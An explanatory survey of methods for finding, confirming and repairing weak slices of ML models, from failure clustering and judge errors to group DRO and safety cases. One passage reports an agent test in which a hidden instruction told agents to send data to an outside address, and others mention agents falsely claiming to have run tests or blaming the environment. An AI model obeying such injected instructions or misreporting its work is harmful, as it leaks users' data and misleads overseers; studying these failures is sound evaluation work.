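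### Separating hard requests from easy ones

Two requests on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty. A model may write a good romantic story but a poor romantic adventure story about a robot. An ordinary embedding places the two requests close together, so a cluster containing both has a mediocre average score. A tester may then wrongly conclude that the model is bad at romantic stories.

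Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, represent each request by a box instead of a point. General requests get large boxes, and a request with extra conditions should get a smaller box inside the larger one. The degree to which request a is a special case of request b is

p(b | a) = volume shared by the boxes of a and b / volume of the box of a.

If the robot story has a volume of 2, the romantic story has a volume of 10, and they share 1.9, then the robot story is a special case of the romantic story to a degree of 0.95. The romantic story is a special case of the robot story to a degree of only 0.19. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

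The researchers trained the boxes on about 203,000 examples, including real requests that GPT-4.1 had rewritten in increasingly general forms. They then used the boxes to predict how well 17 language models had answered new requests, by averaging the scores of the five nearest known requests. The typical prediction error was 1.53, compared with 1.83 for random choice and 1.61 for the main baseline, an ordinary embedding trained on the same data. That data made the baseline treat "more specific" as "similar". An ordinary embedding trained without the data on special cases had an error of 1.56, so more than half of the boxes' advantage over the main baseline comes from how the baseline was trained.

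Bhuiya and colleagues report that boxes reveal 13.5% more weaknesses than points. That figure adds up the counts for every minimum cluster size. When clusters of all sizes are counted once, the gain is 7.7%. A cluster in a tree counts as a weakness if its average score is roughly in the lowest quarter. Ten low-scoring requests that merge only with each other form nine nested clusters, so the count can exceed the number of separate weaknesses. The study also used different clustering procedures for boxes and points, and left human review of the clusters for later because of the cost. The results suggest that boxes mix fewer good answers into the weak clusters, but not that a developer would learn of 13.5% more problems.

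### Asking a person about borderline cases

A tester who has noticed one odd mistake may want to find others like it. GPT-5 wrongly answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and "South" when asked which way someone would go from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. Perhaps the model associates cold cities with the north. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) propose that an algorithm select possible further examples and a person judge whether each belongs to the same slice. A small classifier learns from each judgment, and the most effective strategies select the examples on which it is least certain.

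They tested the idea on online comments with toxicity labels, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. For the slice "disagree", which is based on readers' reactions, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with labels for 250 of the 12,504 comments. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. It reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Slices about a group of people, such as "female" or "christian", needed only a few hundred labels. Comments in these slices often share words, whereas comments that readers found sad may have few words in common.

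These accuracies measure how well each method identifies members of the slice, not how often the toxicity classifier errs. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 20% of comments belonged to it, a method that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. Zhang and colleagues also report the highest test accuracy that each method reached, which tends to overstate performance. The slices existed before the experiment, so the study shows that a few labels can extend a known group to new comments, which is separate from discovering a group or showing that the model is weak on it.

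### Generating new questions

Fixed benchmarks contain only the questions that someone has already written. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, have a language model write new ones, using web search and a Python environment to check the reference answers. The search starts from benchmark questions and works in two modes. "Macro" steps ask for questions on topics that the search has not yet covered. "Micro" steps vary an existing question, for example by replacing a name. To choose which question v to build on next, the method computes

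failures among its offspring / visits to v + β√(ln(visits to its parent) / visits to v).

When β = 0.5 and the parent has 40 visits, a question with 12 failures in 20 visits scores 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81, while one with 2 failures in 4 visits scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The search therefore tries the second question, for which it has less data.

GPT-5.2 then describes what went wrong in each failure, and the method clusters embeddings of the question and this description together. To name a cluster, a language model is given some typical failures. It also gets failures from the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These contrasts should help avoid names that are too broad, such as "people with umbrellas" for a detector that finds most people with umbrellas.

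Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on 500 questions each, 100 for each of five starting benchmarks. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The questions came from a search that prioritizes likely failures, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Models with higher error rates also had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that such models fail in more diverse ways. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that more failures give the clustering algorithm more material. The following figures combine their error rates and cluster counts for four models:

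| Model | Failures in 500 questions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many failures as DeepSeek and nearly twice as many clusters. Clusters averaged 11 to 14 members for all four models, so the number of clusters would rise with the number of failures even if the models' failures were equally diverse. Fewer failures could likewise explain the drop from 16 clusters for GPT-3.5 to 5 for GPT-5.2, since the error rate fell from 75% to 29%.

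The number of clusters may still carry some information beyond the error rate. An early Mistral 7B model and a much later 8B model both had 16 clusters, although their error rates were 81% and 57%. A fair comparison would cluster the same number of failures from each model, say 200.

The clusters are only moderately stable. For five models, 32% to 51% of the failures ended up in no cluster. Huang and colleagues varied the settings of the clustering algorithm and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting. On average, these pairs stayed together in 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. At the lower end, a pair was separated in nearly half the settings, though the researchers call this robust.

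Their theoretical argument that micro steps will confirm a weakness is also weaker than it sounds. It shows that, with enough variations of a failed question, at least one more failure is almost certain. A model that fails 5% of the variations hardly has a systematic weakness there, yet testing 50 of them has a 92% chance of producing another failure.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, rather than by subject. The method records whether each of 18 models passed or failed each task. Tasks that the same models fail go in the same cluster, even if one is about anatomy and another is about Python. Saban started with 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks, kept the 1,253 that at least one of four strong models had failed, and sorted those into 25 clusters.

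The aim is to diagnose a new model with few tasks. Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters from the left-out model's weakest to its strongest. The table compares sampling methods by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match with the true ranking and about 0 for a random order.

| Tasks | Random | Spread over benchmarks | Spread over clusters |
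|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that about 90% of cluster pairs are in the right order, compared with 67% for 0.34. Spreading the sample over clusters works much better than the alternatives at 10 and 50 tasks, but hardly better than random choice at 25. By 100 tasks, spreading the sample over benchmarks works just as well. The goal also favours the method, because a sample that covers the clusters is naturally good at ranking them.

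A more serious problem is that many of the failures may not be real. All four strong models failed the same 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each question has four options, so four models guessing independently would all be wrong on only about 32% of them, or 158. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet should do far better than guessing, so a scoring fault is a much more likely explanation. For example, the software may have failed to find the chosen letter in a longer answer. All four models also failed the same 453 of 500 simple Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark.

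MMLU and MBPP account for 809 of the 836 tasks that all four models failed. Saban treats clusters that mix knowledge questions with programming tasks as a sign that the same weakness causes both kinds of failure, but faulty scorers on both benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

The cluster names are also unreliable. GPT-5.4 named each cluster from five examples. When GPT-5.4-nano relabelled 15 clusters from an earlier version, the two models chose the same type of failure for 11. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models disagreed about whether a failure came from missing knowledge or bad reasoning, which a developer would want to know. GPT-5.4-nano also judged that only 55% of sampled tasks fitted their cluster's name. The share was 93% for arithmetic clusters and 30% for parts of the largest cluster.

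Saban applied the same method to 363 conversations with five models and found six well-separated clusters. Five models can produce only 32 patterns of passes and failures, so the good separation is not surprising. One cluster is easy to name because it consists of 162 mostly long conversations that every model failed. Another contains 21 conversations that only GPT-5.4 failed, and Saban attributes those failures to the test software.

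### When the judge is wrong

Even an accurate judge can produce a misleading collection of failures if failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge correctly classifies about 95% of both the failures and the good conversations. It flags about 475 real failures and 475 good conversations, so half of the flagged conversations are not failures. If the judge's mistakes share a cause, such as a bias against short answers, they can form a coherent cluster of their own.

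Saban's experiments with agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) show how large the errors can be. In 630 runs, an agent received a programming workflow with a hidden instruction to send data to an outside address. A language model judged from the transcript whether the attack had succeeded, while a log recorded whether any network command had run.

| Attack | Model | Successful according to the judge | Network command ran |
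|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy workload | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Heavy workload | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 0% |
| Split into steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| Split into steps | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 92% |

Under the heavy workload, the agents described the harmful script without running it, but the judge counted this as running it. With the split attack, the judge missed all nine runs in which Claude Sonnet executed a command. Clustering by the judge's verdicts would therefore have marked the wrong attack as Sonnet's weakness.

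Wrong reference answers can also cause an accurate judge to mark good answers as failures. In human checks of PROBELLM, the judge always compared answers with the references correctly, but only about 94% of the references were correct. GPT-5.2 failed 21% of the questions developed from the SuperGLUE benchmark. If 6% of those questions had wrong references and GPT-5.2 answered them correctly, they would account for more than a quarter of its apparent failures.

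Human votes can also be misleading. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to find abnormal model rankings in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' answers. The simplest safeguard is a record that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text, such as the network log, but many requests have no such record.

### Clusters of use

Recorded conversations show what people ask for, which may differ from any benchmark, but they are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models without employees reading them. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details. Clio clusters the descriptions, and a language model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio discards clusters with too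 few users or conversations, and a final check removes any whose summary still contains private information.

In a sample of a million conversations, the largest category Clio found was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation and playing the game master in a role-playing game. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the resulting clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, challenges the claim that it protects privacy.

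These clusters group conversations by what people use Claude for. "App development" is large because many people ask for it, and its size doesn't show how often Claude does it badly. The 94% figure measures how well Clio recognises topics, not how well it finds failures. Because the clusters include both good and bad conversations, they can provide the totals needed to calculate failure rates, which a collection of failures alone lacks. For example, an analyst can colour the map by the share of refusals. If Claude refused 30% of the requests in one cluster and 2% elsewhere, that cluster would be a candidate for a systematic weakness, but someone would still need to check whether the refusals were mistaken.

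Tamkin and colleagues similarly used Clio to look for kinds of conversation that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged too often or too rarely. Clio also helped them find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

The privacy rules limit what such a search can find. Because each cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, a serious failure that affected 30 people would not appear as its own cluster. This rule is most likely to remove rare failures, which average accuracy also hides.

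### Agent transcripts and missing denominators

Agent transcripts can contain hundreds of steps, so researchers increasingly have language models read them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A judge model summarises each run under six headings, including how the agent planned, how it checked its work and the root cause of any failure. The method then clusters the summaries into types.

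The judge assigns one root cause to each run, so a failure like E in the first table has to count as either a false report or an ignored instruction. The judge is also given facts about the score and the intended solution. These should help it find the mistake, but when the score shows that a run failed, the judge may label steps as careless that it would have accepted in a successful run. Comparing its labels with those of a judge that was not given the score would show how large this effect is.

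A list of failure types doesn't show which behaviours cause failure, because it leaves out the successful runs. Suppose an agent finished without running the tests in 80 of 100 failed runs and in 720 of 900 successful runs. The share is 80% in both groups, so skipping the tests does not distinguish failures from successes.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this mistake. It used Docent, a transcript-analysis tool (Meng et al., 2025), on 1,634 transcripts from 36 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. GPT-5 flagged behaviours such as self-correction and verification, and the analysis compared the success rates of runs with and without each flag. Even this comparison can mislead, because a better model may both check its work more often and succeed more often for other reasons. As with dark clothing and night images, the remedy is to compare similar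 cases, which here means runs of the same model on similar tasks.

Small samples are another difficulty. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) examined 32 runs of a programming agent, half of them successful. In 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones, the agent recognised that it lacked some knowledge but submitted its solution anyway. If these five cases had fallen among the 32 runs at random, at least four would have been in the failed half about 17% of the time. The paper presents the pattern as a candidate, and it is worth testing on more runs.

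Some behaviours can occur only in certain runs, so their rates should be calculated over those runs. For example, an agent can give up after a failed test only in runs where a test fails. If this happens in 200 of 1,000 runs and the agent gives up in 50, the rate is 5% of all runs but 25% of runs with a failed test. The instructions in *AgentHabit* (2026) require every way of sorting transcripts to include a label for those in which the behaviour could not occur, with a rule for when to use it.

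*UpBench* (2025) instead uses the marking scheme to get the denominators for its failure rates. It covers paid freelance jobs, each with a list of requirements, such as including data visualisations in a report. The method clusters the requirements rather than the answers and calculates how often agents fail each cluster. If a piece of work fails several requirements, each failure counts towards that requirement's cluster. The method needs requirements written in advance, so it would miss an agent's false claim to have run the tests unless a requirement covered it.

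A named behaviour also needs testing on new cases, just as a described slice of photographs does. *TraceDance* (2026) provides a way to do this for coding agents. It catalogues bad behaviours, such as blaming the environment for errors that the agent's own changes caused, and reports results on 87 benchmarks that each test one behaviour. It separately clusters 20,000 recorded sessions by subject and task. The benchmark scores show how well a model handles situations designed to provoke a behaviour, but *TraceDance* warns that they do not show how often the behaviour occurs.

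Estimating that frequency requires both kinds of evidence. If an agent wrongly blames the environment in half of the test cases, and its own changes cause an error in 2% of real tasks in recorded sessions, the behaviour should affect about 1% of real tasks. This assumes that the test cases are as difficult as the real ones. Designers often make test cases harder, so the true figure may well be lower.

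## Retraining and data collection experiments

A team that has confirmed a weak slice can collect or generate more examples of it, give the existing examples more weight in training, or stop using the model under that condition. Yu and colleagues list the first two as straightforward uses of a discovered slice, but neither is certain to work. Restricting use is more predictable, but the system must be able to recognise the condition. A car could hand control to its driver at dusk, when the detector misses 200 of 2,000 pedestrians, but not only when a pedestrian is wearing dark clothing, because it would have to detect the pedestrian first.

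### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 4% of the data has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

min over θ of [ max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Suppose one detector misses 30% of people in dark clothing at dusk and 5% of everyone else, while another misses 12% and 8%. The second is better by this standard, even though it misses 816 of the 10,000 pedestrians and the first misses only 600.

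*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Every training example had a known group label.

| Average / worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 82.5% / 65.7% |
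| Group DRO, full training | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 82.8% / 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The network already classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. When training stops early, the network can't fit every group well. Ordinary training then leaves accuracy low on the rare groups, while group DRO raises it but lowers average accuracy by one to four points.

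### Discovered groups in place of true ones

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for applying group DRO when nobody has labelled the groups. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, clusters its internal representations of the training examples within each class, and then trains a second model with the clusters as groups. The reasoning is that a model can only treat two subclasses differently if it represents them differently, so subclasses with very different accuracy should have at least somewhat different representations.

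The table compares GEORGE with training on the true groups. CelebA's worst group is blond men. For skin lesions, the weak group is images without a coloured patch. The patch appears only beside benign lesions, so images that contain it are easy to classify.

| | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Skin, no patch (AUROC) | Skin, overall (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% | 95.7% | 0.922 | 0.957 |
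| GEORGE | 53.7% | 94.6% | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 89.3% | 92.8% | 0.923 | 0.933 |

On CelebA, GEORGE achieved about a quarter of the gain possible with true group labels. Its best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but only about 14% of the cluster's members were men, so optimizing the second model for that cluster mostly meant optimizing for blond women. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from the pretrained network BiT, 93% of the cluster were men and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT embeddings did worse than the model's own representation on the other datasets, and a developer without group labels would not know which to choose.

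On skin lesions, even retraining with the true groups brought no real improvement, and overall performance fell. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that a model neglects because they are rare from groups that are inherently hard. Roughly half of the benign images have no patch, so there was no shortage for reweighting to correct. A clinic could still use the finding by setting a separate alarm threshold for images without a patch.

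More recent methods have narrowed the gap on some datasets. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared several of them using the same pretrained network. These are worst-group accuracies, including those on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds:

| | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 34.1% |
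| ShortcutProbe (2025) | no | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 32.7% |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | no | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | yes | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 44.1% |

MD-PEEL, Alavi's own method, comes closest to covering the whole process from discovery to repair. It compares captions of the model's mistakes with captions of its confident successes, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. An image editor then changes the suspected feature, and the model trains on the edited pictures. The hypotheses identified the right feature on most datasets, but the edits often failed, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. When Alavi replaced the editor with exact edits, accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 72.0% to 94.1%. The study is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that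 AI tools helped with the theory, code and text, so its results need independent replication.

Last-layer retraining takes the least compute of the repairs in the table. A network's last layer turns its internal features into a prediction. The method freezes everything before that layer and refits only the last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. This can only work if the frozen features contain the information required for the repair. Alavi tried a version that uses edited images instead of group labels. On bird photographs with a pretrained network, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. On small pictures of cats and dogs with a network trained from scratch, it reached only 19.0% because the network had never learned to represent the animals well, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%.

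### Dividing a labelling budget

New examples cost money, and the slice with the highest error rate is not always the one where they help most. Slice Tuner, which Tae and Whang published in 2021, estimates a learning curve for each slice. It trains the model on samples of different sizes, measures the slice's loss each time, and fits a curve of the form

loss = b × n⁻ᵃ

where n is the number of training examples from the slice and a describes how quickly more data helps. It then chooses the numbers of new examples that minimise the total predicted loss within the budget.

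Suppose a detector's training data contain 1,000 people in dark clothing at dusk and 1,000 cyclists. The detector misses 30% of the first group, with a = 0.1, and 20% of the second, with a = 0.5. The team can afford 2,000 new labels and uses the miss rate as the loss.

| New labels, dark clothing at dusk | New labels, cyclists | Miss rate, dark clothing at dusk | Miss rate, cyclists | Average of the two |
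|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 30.0% | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| 300 | 1,700 | 29.2% | 12.2% | 20.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 26.9% | 20.0% | 23.4% |

Spending 85% of the budget on cyclists, the group with the lower miss rate, gives the lowest average. Slice Tuner can also penalise slices whose loss is above average, which would shift more of the labelling budget to dark clothing. But the curve for dark clothing is so flat that halving its miss rate would take 1,024 times as many examples, or about a million. A team that saw this curve might do better to improve the camera or restrict driving at dusk.

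Learning curves are uncertain for small slices, and adding examples of one slice can change the error rate on another. Slice Tuner therefore collects data in rounds and updates the curves between rounds.

### Targeted against random data

Extra training data often help however they are chosen, so a fair test compares targeted examples with the same number of ordinary ones. In AdaVision's fine-tuning test, ordinary images accounted for about half of the gain. The repairs reported with HiBug and LADDER need the same comparison.

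Alavi ran a version of this test on bird photographs where both the background and a watermark were misleading. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Training on edits chosen at random from a library raised it to 76.3%, and training on the same number of selected edits raised it to 98.2%. But some edits in the library were harmful because they pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the old label, so part of the 22-point advantage probably comes from rejecting those edits rather than from finding the right weakness.

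Bad edits can sharply reduce accuracy. In the same experiment, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the edits were meant to change only the background but 5% of them changed the bird without changing the label. A team that generates examples of a weak slice should have people check a sample before training on them.

### Training examples from language model failures

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) uses clusters of failures to write new examples for language model systems. Its method, Forge, alternates between improving a system's prompt and improving its training data. For example, an agent that had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify missed one because it read only the first page of results. It later accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge groups both failures under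 "incomplete paginated search" and generates new tasks around that failure.

Forge creates four kinds of example from each failure. Positive examples require the same correction in a new setting, and negative examples show where that correction would be wrong. Boundary examples change the one condition that decides the answer, and stress examples add distractions. A second agent checks each example, and Forge adds those that pass to the training data.

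Yuan and Qian added the parts one at a time and averaged the results over eight benchmarks:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.7 |
| Prompt search | 64.2 |
| Prompt search and examples based on random tasks | 62.4 |
| The same, with examples based on failures | 68.2 |
| The same, with the four kinds of example | 72.2 |

Random synthetic examples made the system slightly worse, so the gain does not come from quantity alone. Yuan and Qian also used Forge's examples to train the model's weights with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Scores rose from 57% to 65% on questions that require several searches, from 69% to 73% on financial terms, and from 43% to 51% on Chinese law. In this experiment, they compared the enlarged data only with the original data, and they left it to future work to separate the effect of size from that of selection. The scores are whole percentages,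 which is consistent with about 100 test questions. If so, an eight-point difference on one benchmark could be chance, although Forge's data also helped in all nine tests with other prompt-search methods.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmarks. For example, Forge recorded the answer "Michael J. Fox" as a failure because the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". Training on such failures teaches the system to match the answer key, which may not help the system's users.

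### When one repair exposes another weakness

A model often relies on several misleading cues, or shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study what happens when developers know about only one of them. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, 95% of the city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects at the same rates. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when the background, the object or both do not match the car.

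| Method | Cue labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Reducing the model's reliance on one cue widened the gap for the other cue, and group DRO more than doubled it. Worst-group accuracy does not reveal this because it improved every time, and the worst group is the one where both cues mislead.

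Methods that infer the groups from a model's mistakes had the same problem. EIIL infers them from a briefly trained model. When that model had trained for one pass through the data, EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but raised the object gap to 24.7. After two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8. The network learns the background first and the object later, so the weakness that EIIL repairs depends on how long the model trains before EIIL infers the groups.

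Alavi offers an explanation that does not require the model to rely more on the remaining cue. In a simple linear model, each cue adds to the correct class's score when it agrees with the label and subtracts from it when it misleads. Suppose the car itself contributes 3, the background 2 and the object 4, and the prediction is correct when the total is positive.

| Background | Object | Before | Without the background |
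|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 9 | 7 |
| misleads | agrees | 5 | 7 |
| agrees | misleads | 1 | −1 |
| misleads | misleads | −3 | −1 |

In the third row, the background cue offset the misleading object cue, so removing the background cue makes a correct prediction wrong. The lowest score still rises, from −3 to −1. Removing the object cue instead would leave totals of 5 and 1, so the model would classify every group correctly even while still using the background. It is therefore better to repair the strongest shortcut first.

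Tests on the bird photographs were consistent with this account. Removing the background's influence raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, repairing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on groups where only the unrepaired ones were misleading. The linear account is incomplete, though. In an experiment with four shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points on groups that it predicted would be unaffected.

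Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on images altered for each suspected kind of shortcut, and another classifier determines how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, the three gaps shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But developers must already know the kinds of shortcut, which slice discovery is supposed to find. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) treats several shortcuts at once but describes the effects of their interaction as unknown. Penalties against shortcuts also sometimes suppress the features that truly determine the label, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*

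### Measuring the improvement

Measuring a repair against the examples that revealed the slice overstates the improvement. Because the search picked the slice for its high miss rate, that rate tends to be lower on new examples even if retraining has changed nothing. Experiments therefore need to test the old and new models on the same new examples.

Examples used for retraining are even less suitable for testing the new model, because a network can memorise them. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, a network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 99.9% of the worst group's training images but only 41.1% of its test images. If a team added its 400 test pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk to the training data, the new detector might find nearly all of them and still miss 30% of other people in the same conditions.

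Data used to choose between versions of a model are not independent either. Sohoni and colleagues raised GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.2% to 83.8% just by using true group labels to decide which stage of training to keep. Yuan and Qian kept a separate test set that they did not use for such choices. They also had GPT-5.5 compare every synthetic example with the test questions, checked a tenth of the examples by hand, and found no duplicates.

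The final test also needs a definition of the slice that doesn't come from the discovery method. Measured on GEORGE's clusters, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 56.7% to 70.8%. Measured on the true groups, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%. The improvement was about the same, but the clusters overstated the repaired model's worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

Testing both models on the same people gives a more precise estimate of the change in miss rate. Suppose that, among 500 new pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, the retrained detector finds 60 whom the old one missed and misses 20 whom the old one found. The miss rate has fallen by eight percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8. If the detectors were tested on different sets of 500 people and had miss rates of 30% and 22%, the standard error would be about 2.8. The same test should include people in light clothing at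 dusk, people in dark clothing by day and ordinary daytime scenes, since retraining could have made the detector worse on any of them.

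## Slices in safety requirements and residual-risk arguments

When a retrained detector does better on people it has not seen before who are wearing dark clothing at dusk, someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to use on the road. Engineers justify such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They can include a requirement in the safety case that addresses a weak slice. The developers also have to show that the residual risk is acceptable, including the risk that remains after the repair.

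### From a finding to a requirement

Before confirming the slice, the team needs a condition that any two testers would apply the same way. "Dusk" could mean the time from sunset until the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, and "dark" could mean clothing that reflects less than 10% of visible light. The team then photographs 400 new people who meet the condition, chosen without looking at the detector's output. Suppose the detector again misses 120 of them (30%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 35%).

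Next comes the hazard. The team recreates the condition in a simulator or on a test track to find out whether the car fails to brake. If it does, the slice is no longer just a potential triggering condition. The team also needs the exposure, meaning how often the car will meet the condition. In the test set, 4% of pedestrians wore dark clothing at dusk. If traffic recordings put the share at 12% on the intended routes, the overall miss rate there is

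0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 5% = 8%,

compared with 6% in the test set, although the detector has not changed.

This sum also gives a limit for the slice. If the rest of the safety case relies on an overall miss rate of at most 6%, everyone else uses up 4.4 points. That leaves 1.6 points for dark clothing at dusk, or a miss rate of 1.6/0.12 = 13.3%. With some margin, the requirement could read:

> From sunset until the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, the detector shall miss no more than 10% of pedestrians who are within 50 metres and whose clothing reflects less than 10% of visible light. Testers shall show this with 95% confidence, using one picture of each of at least 400 people who do not appear in the data used to train or choose the model.

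With 400 people, the detector passes if it misses at most 29 (7.25%). If its true miss rate were 10%, it would pass only about 4% of the time. The test is demanding for a detector only slightly better than the limit, since one with a true miss rate of 7% would fail nearly 40% of the time. The team should also record failed attempts, because if five successive versions all had a true miss rate of 10% and each got a fresh test, at least one would pass about 17% of the time.

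Besides retraining the detector or restricting its use, the team could add a sensor or limit the car's speed at dusk. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would also reduce misses, but it could cause "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for objects that are not people. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) considers both hazards for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian the more severe hazard, but one the driver can usually control by braking. A driver cannot counteract ghost braking, however, so a limit on misses at dusk needs a matching limit on false alarms at dusk.

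### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448, which defines triggering conditions, developers identify potential ones and judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable. If it isn't, they modify the system or restrict its use. They then evaluate the residual risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable level of risk, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the system meets this criterion, such as a set number of hours of endurance testing without hazardous behaviour. A confirmed slice belongs with the known scenarios, so slice discovery is one way to move a condition from the unknown group to the known one.

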